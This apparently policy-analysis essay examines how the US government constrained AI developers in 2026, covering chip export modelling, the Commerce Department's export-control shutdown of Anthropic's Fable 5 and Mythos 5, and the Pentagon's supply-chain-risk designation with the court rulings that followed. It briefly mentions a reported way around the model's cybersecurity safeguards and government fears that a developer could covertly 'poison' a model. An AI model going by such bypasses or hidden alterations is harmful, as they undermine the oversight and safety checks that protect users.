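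Rhodium Group modelled how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms under two policies. Under the looser one, Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. Under the stricter one, the United States enforces the limits on renting and smuggling and ends H200 sales.

| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
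|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Even if Huang is right that strict controls would make Chinese production take off, the American lead in 2030 would be fivefold, the same as under the looser policy with slow Chinese growth, and the lead in 2027 would be larger. On these figures, the substitution argument does not show that controls would backfire within the decade. The argument is stronger over a longer period, because a China with its own chip industry would no longer need American permission. Rhodium Group thinks a muddled path between the two policies is most likely.

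Even a perfectly enforced control would limit only the supply of chips. A licence can determine who gets a chip and on what terms, but not which model the owner trains, what safeguards the model has or whether the developer publishes the weights. American-owned chips can also end up serving Chinese models (Bresnick 2026, *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*). Chip controls therefore give Washington partial power to stop foreign developers and little power to direct them.

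Chip export controls give the US government even less power over American developers, because a sale from Nvidia to a data centre in Texas is not an export. To restrict Anthropic's models in June 2026, the Commerce Department had to apply the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to the models themselves.

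## Export controls on AI models: the June 2026 shutdown

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get an export licence before any foreign national could use either version, and Anthropic shut both down worldwide that night. The United States had never before used export controls to pull a commercial AI product off the market, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

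Commerce acted through an "is-informed" letter, which applies to one company, whereas most export rules apply to everyone who sells a certain item. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tells the company that it now needs a licence for something it could previously export without one, and the requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. Commerce has fairly regularly sent such letters to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment about particular customers in China, and public restrictions have often followed, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

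### From a rule about foreigners to a worldwide shutdown

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement would last until further notice, and breaking it would bring criminal and civil penalties.

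In the export regulations, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any company not incorporated in the United States. Giving a foreign person controlled technology inside the United States counts as an export to their home country, known as a deemed export. The letter therefore covered a French engineer working in Chicago on a visa as well as one living in France. It also covered every foreign destination, so Anthropic would apparently have needed a licence even to serve an American on holiday in France. It could still freely serve only citizens and permanent residents inside the United States.

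Anthropic could not identify its foreign users because, according to the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka, it does not collect users' nationality. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have cut off foreigners abroad but not those in the United States. To keep serving Americans, the company would have had to check the identity documents of a vast number of people in a few hours. If it had left the models on, it would have been knowingly serving foreigners. Applying for licences would not have solved the problem quickly either, since Lutnick had asked for individually validated ones, which are meant for particular transactions and are a poor fit for a public chatbot.

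By midnight Anthropic had disabled both models for every customer, leaving its older models available. The ban also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix whatever worried the government. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to models it was testing.

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls can work only where officials can track goods at physical chokepoints. The speed of the shutdown counts against this argument for models like Fable 5. Customers reached the model through computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners ran, so one company could end everyone's access. The argument is much stronger for models whose weights anyone can download.

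### Two accounts of June 12

The order came after Amazon researchers reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against cybersecurity misuse. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the finding to officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross then called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and cited a check by the National Security Agency as proof of the problem, according to press reports collected in Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026).

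The administration says it tried to avoid an order. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government had asked Anthropic to pause the release but failed to persuade it. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" and a breakdown of trust. The official also claimed that Anthropic had said Amodei was out of reach at a wellness retreat. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, called the order a reluctant last resort and said the company had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

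A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that there was no retreat and that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The source also said that the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Anthropic argued publicly that the reported weakness was narrow and that other models on the market could do the same things. It also argued that recalling products for such a reason would stop nearly all new releases if the government did it to every company. Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, backed the company in an open letter. It also quotes a person close to Anthropic as saying that the government had tested Fable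 5 before its release and approved it.

These accounts conflict over who was unreasonable but largely agree on the sequence. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model, Anthropic had not done so by late afternoon, and the order arrived the same day. It is harder to judge how dangerous the weakness was. Anthropic later reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing body, had tested both the original and the improved safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If that is right, it is difficult to understand why officials treated the weakness as an emergency. However, this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, published just after the company and the government had settled.

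Officials also gave more than one reason for the order. In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within weeks. Fixing Fable 5 would help with the risk Lutnick cited, but waiting for the government to strengthen its security meant a delay however good the model's safeguards were.

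In its statement, Anthropic supported giving the government the power to block unsafe releases under "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but complained that the order met none of those conditions. Amodei had called for such a power only days earlier, in an essay that also asked for protection against political favouritism. Some observers suspected that politics had played a part in the order, because the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic that year in a separate dispute. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. That is suspicious, but officials might also have singled out Anthropic because it had not done what they asked.

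### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15 and kept talking to the government for the next two weeks. The company had strong reasons to settle. Its best products were offline, and a few weeks earlier it had filed confidentially to go public at a valuation above $900 billion.

On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. It removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. About 100 organisations regained access, according to reports cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Exempting the foreign employees was probably essential. The first letter did not forbid Anthropic to serve an American power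 company, but such a company has employees who are not citizens, and Anthropic couldn't tell which employee was using the model.

Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. For a few days, a cabinet secretary chose which organisations could use one of the world's most capable models. This was closer to directing the company than to stopping it. Meanwhile, OpenAI was limiting the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request.

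Lutnick withdrew the controls entirely on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

| Dates in 2026 | Customers with access to Fable 5 | Customers with access to Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9–12 | The general public | A small group of partners |
| June 12–26 | None | None |
| June 26–30 | None | About 100 approved US organisations, as Anthropic reconnected them |
| From July 1 | The general public | The approved US organisations, with talks about adding others |

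Anthropic made three commitments in return, as Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists them from the withdrawal letter. It would look for security risks and address them, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and tell the government about malicious activity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) is more specific:

- Government partners get early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in an area relevant to national security. They can test both the model and its safeguards before a broad release, with Anthropic's engineers assigned to help.
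- Anthropic quickly notifies the government of significant ways around its safeguards and of patterns of misuse. It also shares its reports on threats before it publishes them.
- Anthropic sets up teams for joint research and gives the government computing power for testing.
- Anthropic works with the government and other developers towards a voluntary security standard for the industry.

Some of this continued existing work, since Anthropic had been testing models with the government for nearly two years. The company also immediately trained a new filter to block the behaviour in Amazon's report, accepting that Fable 5 would refuse more harmless programming requests as a result.

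The published commitments have little to do with nationality. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear what Anthropic had changed to prevent access by foreign nationals, even though the June 12 letter restricted only foreign nationals and use abroad. The simplest explanation is that officials wanted better safeguards and more cooperation, and used the rule about foreigners because it was the quickest legal way to get them.

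The settlement also left the government with influence over Mythos 5. After June 30 Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give the model to anyone, but it said it was still coordinating with the government about which other partners should have it. Commerce had kept the right to reimpose the controls "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented a customer suing over the order, points out that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing them and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic therefore has good reason to treat the commitments as binding.

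### Whether the order was lawful

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. A provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military-intelligence users in certain countries. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the emerging-technology power before.

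The regulations define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, so it is unclear whether they cover AI models. The design of a missile engine clearly qualifies, because people need it to build the engine. Mayer Brown observes that the letter placed controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without naming any item that people need the models to make or use. Rozenshtein thinks controls on model weights would be easier to defend, but Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a licence rule for weights alone would have applied mainly to the company's foreign staff.

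Rozenshtein also suggests that some of a model's answers could count as technology, for example if they helped someone build software for cyberattacks. That might justify controls on dangerous answers. It is a much weaker reason to ban a Canadian who wants help with a contract, unless the safeguards are so poor that the government can't trust them to separate dangerous uses from harmless ones. Anthropic and the administration disagreed about whether the safeguards could be trusted to do that.

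Even if a model is a controlled item, using it remotely may not be an export. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person, and a Fable 5 user sends questions and receives answers without seeing the weights, code or design. That reading fits BIS's earlier opinions on cloud software. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

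Commerce's best reply may be distillation, in which a developer asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this, so it would be awkward for the company to argue that access gives nothing away. But according to Harvard Law Review, the rules on ordinary software are an unhelpful precedent for Commerce. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the regulations do not treat giving someone that version as a deemed export. Distillation may well be a more practical way to copy a product than reconstructing source code, which would weaken the comparison. Even so, the order was broader than the risk of distillation would justify, because it covered people who sent a single question as well as those who sent millions.

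The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would settle this point for items already under export control. Mayer Brown infers from the bill that BIS lacks the power today. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency arguably has. If enacted, the bill would put Commerce in a much stronger position in any similar case, but Commerce would still have to show that the model itself was a controlled item.

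The order was also far broader than the danger it cited. Section 744.22 concerns military-intelligence users in a limited set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, while the letter covered every foreign person, including British government testers. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it finds no precedent for using this section to require a licence for everyone.

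A defender of the order could argue that a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account in Canada, and that a company unable to tell which users are foreign is unlikely to identify spies. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out a similar case for acting first and settling the technical dispute afterwards. This would be a fair defence of a ban lasting a weekend or two, but it is less convincing for one with no end date.

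Commerce could have chosen a more orderly method. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a temporary control on any model with specified dangerous abilities, so every developer would know the limits in advance. This would address the complaint that the government singled out one company, but not the objection about remote access.

### The lawsuit and the questions from Congress

Anthropic negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and depends on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada, so even a ban limited to foreigners would have stopped them from using Fable 5. Legion asked the judge to set the order aside and planned to seek an injunction in the meantime.

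Among other claims, Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act and that the models' answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions.

Legion's suit might have been hard to win despite the doubts about the order. Judges tend to defer to the government on national security, and the 2018 act exempts export-control decisions from the statute companies usually use to challenge federal agencies. In *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2020), the same court, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, dismissed a claim that the export regulations went beyond the act. But FedEx was objecting to the burden the regulations put on its deliveries, whereas Legion could argue that using a chatbot is not an export at all. No judge decided the question. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access,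 according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

Meanwhile, four members of Congress had sent Lutnick twelve questions on June 18 (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin asked what evidence showed a military-intelligence risk, whether other models had the same abilities, and who would decide when access could return. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology for control.

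Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, addressed part of this at a House hearing in July, testifying that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). The departments of State, Defense and Energy review export licence applications, but BIS can send an is-informed letter without their formal approval. Kessler's answer works better for the military-intelligence section, which expressly provides for such letters, than for Lutnick's other legal ground. The members had asked about the separate process for emerging technologies.

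Kessler also denied that the order was "based on a phone call" and said it was based on the government's evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI, which, according to Anthropic, admired the safeguards. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies.

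Another Democrat, Ami Bera, asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a review that is officially voluntary. Kessler replied that developers had now seen that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread if they stay out of the review. President Trump's executive order of June 2, which set up the review, rules out mandatory licensing of AI models, but Kessler's answer makes it risky for a developer to rely on that.

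### What the 18 days prove

The US government can use a 2018 law and one private letter to get a leading AI model withdrawn from all its users within hours. It does not have to convince a court or other departments first. Before June 2026, this was a theory about what export law might allow.

This power is narrower than the shutdown suggests. Export law gave Commerce no authority to stop Americans in the United States from using an American model, and they lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. If developers start checking nationality, a similar letter could leave their domestic business running. Such a letter also would not stop a company's American staff from training a more dangerous model or using it internally, although losing its foreign researchers could slow the work considerably. The letter came three days after Fable 5's release, and it would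 have been useless if Anthropic had published the model's weights on June 9.

The episode is also weaker evidence that the government can find a model's problems on its own. Officials had access to Fable 5 before the public did and, according to the person close to Anthropic, approved it, but they learned of the problem from Amazon.

Nobody knows whether the order would have survived in court, or whether the administration could have kept it in place for six months while customers, investors and allied governments complained. Because Anthropic obeyed, it is also unclear how far Commerce would have gone to punish a refusal. These legal doubts may matter less for short interventions, because a developer that believes an order is unlawful still has to obey it or risk prosecution, and 18 days is less time than most lawsuits take to reach a first ruling. By then the government may have got what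 it wanted and withdrawn the order, as it did here, leaving the next company that receives a letter with the same uncertainty.

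## Defence contracts and blacklisting

The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March 2026, after the company refused to let the military use its AI for every lawful purpose. Anthropic was already in court against the Pentagon when the Commerce Department restricted its models in June.

The Pentagon's power in this dispute began as that of a customer, who can ask for any terms and go elsewhere if the seller refuses. The Trump administration tried to do much more than that, and two courts have reached different results on whether it could.

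### What the contracts are worth

In June and July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon did not promise to spend that much. Its public notice of the OpenAI agreement shows that it committed just under $2 million at signing, about 1% of the maximum.

Even the full amount would be small for these companies. Anthropic's agreement runs for two years, so it could bring in at most about $100 million a year, or roughly 0.3% of the company's annual revenue at the pace of the first half of 2026. The full amount was about 1.5% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue of roughly $13 billion, and less than 0.1% of the yearly revenue of Google's parent, Alphabet. A developer could lose a contract of this size without much trouble. xAI is a partial exception because it has since become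 part of SpaceX, which launches military satellites under contracts worth billions of dollars.

Anthropic's indirect business with the government is larger. Defence contractors build Claude into products they sell to federal agencies, and many also use it for their own work. Anthropic estimated that losing all its business with agencies and defence contractors would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Even $2 billion would be twenty times the most Anthropic could earn from the Pentagon agreement in a year. The Pentagon's financial leverage therefore depended mainly on whether it could get Anthropic's other customers to stop doing business with it.

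### The two uses Anthropic refused

The terms of Anthropic's military work are unusually well known because the government filed its emails and memoranda in court. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, mostly through other companies' platforms. By January 2026 the usage policy allowed the military to analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and kill people without human control.

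These prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude Gov to do, and it had no technical way to enforce the prohibitions once the model was running on military systems. It could have complained of a breach if it had learned of one, or declined to supply the next model.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where mistakes could have grave consequences. It objected to surveillance partly because Congress wrote the existing rules before AI made it practical to monitor a whole population,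 so a use could be lawful even if legislators had never considered it.

The Pentagon also had a reasonable argument. Elected governments decide how to fight wars, and a military that buys from dozens of companies can't easily operate under a different set of moral limits for each one. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits but expected the Pentagon to call to ask for them in real time. No commander would want to make that call during a missile attack. Amodei accepted on Anthropic's behalf that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. The two sides disagreed over whether a company that refuses to sell its product for a particular purpose is trying to veto what the military does.

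On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services, using the Pentagon's position as a buyer to set terms for the whole industry. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the final break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei dismissed in an internal memo as "safety theater". Its terms are less well documented, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI conceded.

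### From an ultimatum to a blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. Otherwise, the Pentagon would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

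Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the ultimatum expired, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies like the Pentagon. In a post that followed, Hegseth called the company arrogant and ordered that it be designated a supply-chain risk. He also forbade every company that did business with the military to "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

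That last sentence could have done the most damage, because Anthropic's cloud providers, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell to the Pentagon. Read literally, Hegseth's order would have made them choose between Anthropic and the US military. The government later conceded that no statute allowed such an order, but it never withdrew the post. For nearly four weeks, until a court intervened, contractors had to guess whether the Pentagon meant to enforce the order.

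Many agencies obeyed within hours. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models, and the State Department told its staff to cancel everything with the company. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers asked how the orders would affect them. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

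The government issued the formal supply-chain risk designations on March 3, after it had already punished Anthropic. Such a designation lets the government keep a supplier's products out of certain systems and contracts. The main justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated the first business day after Hegseth's post. Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change the model's behaviour during a military operation, and that the company's public comments during the negotiations had made it harder to trust. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. According to press reports in the court record, that operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designations that Anthropic did not object to that use.

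On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the department's components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and extended the ban to all defence contracts.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth made two designations under two laws. The older law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, protects the Pentagon's national security systems, including those for intelligence, weapons and military command. The newer, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and applies across federal procurement, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Challenges to an exclusion under the 2018 act must be filed directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of the notice, according to Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on March 9, one in the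 D.C. Circuit and one in a federal trial court in San Francisco.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
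| First decision | March 26: order suspended | April 8: order left in force |
| Main decision | August 27: Anthropic won | September 25: government won, 2–1 |

### The California rulings

On March 26, Judge Rita Lin suspended the first designation and Trump's and Hegseth's orders while the case continued. In August, she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims without a trial because the important facts were not in dispute.

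By then the government had changed its account of the danger. In mid-March Michael had warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off in the middle of an operation. But Anthropic showed that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon was running it, and that the Pentagon and its contractors tested every new version before using it. The government offered no evidence against this. Its lawyers then argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version, while conceding that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people can't fully inspect. The government's remaining argument was that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic in particular.

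Lin held that distrust was not enough. She read the older law as a defence against covert acts by hostile parties, but Anthropic had stated its position openly. If stubborn bargaining made a supplier a potential adversary, the law would barely limit the Pentagon.

She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. The law allows a designation only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Hegseth asserted that none were, but did not show that anyone had considered them. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was still negotiating with Anthropic, wrote this one himself. On March 4, a day after the designation, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which makes it hard to believe that he saw the company as a likely saboteur.

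Lin's other two grounds were constitutional. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that it should have given the company notice and a chance to respond before acting. She based the finding on notice partly on a recent D.C. Circuit decision, which required the Pentagon to give notice before labelling Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, a Chinese military company.

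The ruling leaves the Pentagon's ordinary power as a buyer intact. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. Debarment, the established procedure for excluding a contractor from government work, normally requires advance notice, but the Pentagon had chosen a faster procedure designed for use against spies and saboteurs.

### The D.C. Circuit's rulings

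But in April a panel of three judges refused to suspend the second designation, although they accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer "some degree of irreparable harm" and that the case raised "novel and difficult questions", as NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports. The judges weighed a limited financial loss to one company against courts managing how the US military obtained vital technology during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

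The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists briefs supporting Anthropic from former service secretaries, retired senior officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Karen Henderson said at the May hearing that she could see no evidence of maliciousness by Anthropic. The other two judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, ruled for the government in September.

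The court's decision depended largely on the word "manipulate". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Katsas's opinion, which holds that the 2018 act covers anyone who might manipulate a product to deny some of its functions, whether or not they mean harm, so Anthropic's good intentions were irrelevant. Its lack of a remote "kill switch" didn't matter much either, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using an old version for ever.

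Katsas and Rao also rejected the other arguments that had succeeded in California:

- On free speech, they held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential, and not for its views on regulating AI.
- On notice, they held that the need for speed justified hearing from Anthropic after the exclusion. Any breach of the act's notice rules was harmless because the Pentagon sent its evidence on March 19, considered Anthropic's reply and rejected it on June 3.
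- On less intrusive measures, they accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude.

Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so covers only deliberate and deceptive subversion, not a company openly enforcing the limits in its contract. She also pointed out that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk being designated a threat itself.

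### Why the results differ

The wording of the two laws explains much of the difference. One law refers to an "adversary" who might "subvert" a system, which is much narrower than the other's "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition, so both rulings could be correct on this point.

The courts also reviewed different acts. Lin reviewed Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to every military contractor. These went far beyond what the Pentagon needed to protect its own systems, and the two posts announcing them are the strongest evidence of retaliation. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only a decision to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain, which looks more like ordinary purchasing.

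But the D.C. Circuit and Lin disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. The D.C. Circuit thought it acted because Anthropic refused to accept the clause. Lin noted that the government's lawyers had said the Pentagon feared secret changes to Claude regardless of what its contract allowed. If that is right, accepting the clause would not have removed the supposed danger. The government might answer that the refusal revealed the danger. That is possible, but it doesn't explain why Michael kept trying to reach a deal after the designation.

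The majority's reading of "manipulate" could also apply to developers other than Anthropic. Every developer shapes its model's behaviour through training, and every commercial model refuses some requests, so an official who disliked a refusal could describe it as denying a function. CCIA, a technology industry association, calls the decision troubling in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and argues that it adds to contractors' uncertainty. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the court for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat.

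The government's best argument concerns reliability. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, contends that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical technology keeps control over some lawful military uses. The military does need to know that its tools will work. This is a strong reason to stop buying from a company, but a weaker reason to give it the same label as a saboteur, particularly when the company has offered to help the military switch to a competitor.

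### Where the cases stand

The second designation remains in force, so the Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its own systems and stop contractors from using it on Pentagon work. These powers cover most of what the first designation did, so Anthropic's win in California did not restore the company's access to the Pentagon. The win did lift the ban at most of the civilian agencies that had imposed one, and it removed the threat to contractors' other business with Anthropic.

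On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or the full D.C. Circuit. It argues in the petition that the September decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but a rehearing is more likely than usual because the panel was split and its holding was broad.

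In California, the government appealed Lin's March order, and both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* predicted that the government would appeal the August ruling too. Litigation over the two designations could easily last for years, and the models in dispute will be out of date by then.

### The government's dependence on Anthropic

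The government found it hard to stop using Anthropic's tools after calling the company a risk. Even in his February 27 post, Hegseth required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. A phase-out is sensible when people rely on a tool, but it suggests that officials did not expect imminent sabotage.

On April 7, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional cybersecurity abilities. Ten days later, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on it. Around the same time, according to press reports that Lin cites, the Office of Management and Budget was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and NASA and the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, so one branch of the Pentagon was reportedly adopting Anthropic's newest model while the Pentagon's lawyers argued that the company's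 products were too dangerous to buy. The D.C. Circuit had just left the second designation in force.

Michael later explained that the Pentagon had got into this position by relying on a single AI supplier for its classified systems, where getting a model approved and working takes much longer than opening an account with a commercial service. "But never again will we be single-threaded with any one model," he said in May, as quoted in Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. Anthropic, for example, spent 18 months in vetting before it received its Top Secret facility clearance.

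Contractors faced the most confusion. In March the Pentagon told them to remove Claude from defence work, but the order was hard to apply to software that Claude had helped to write. Their trade associations complained of "a compliance crisis" with no clear guidance. Lin's injunction then suspended one designation while the other stayed in force, so a contractor halfway through replacing Claude might not have known whether to continue. Accounts also differ on whether the government ended its own contracts with Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts, but government lawyers told Lin that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts. Lin attributed this to her injunction.

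### Punishing a supplier and needing one

This dispute arguably shows that the state can punish a developer that refuses its terms. A few social media posts led much of the government to switch off Anthropic's products, and alarmed the company's customers, before any official had given a written legal reason. Courts undid much of this, but the first order took four weeks and the main ruling six months. If the September decision stands, a future defence secretary will be able to exclude a supplier with far less legal risk.

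The other reading is that the government can't easily do without a leading developer. Its agencies wanted Anthropic's Mythos within weeks of the ban, and its chief negotiator was still seeking a contract after declaring the company a threat. On this view, the punishment was partly a bluff, and Anthropic could resist it because the government needed its product.

Both views are partly right, because they describe different parts of the government over different periods. Hegseth could exclude Anthropic, at least on paper, while the people who defend military networks wanted the best tool available. But they depend on whichever model leads, not on Anthropic in particular. Their dependence was strongest when Claude was the only frontier model on classified systems and Mythos had no equal in cybersecurity. As the Pentagon approves more suppliers, it will find each one easier to replace, and its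 threats will become more credible. A developer with a long lead in some important ability would be harder to replace, and threats against it would be less credible.

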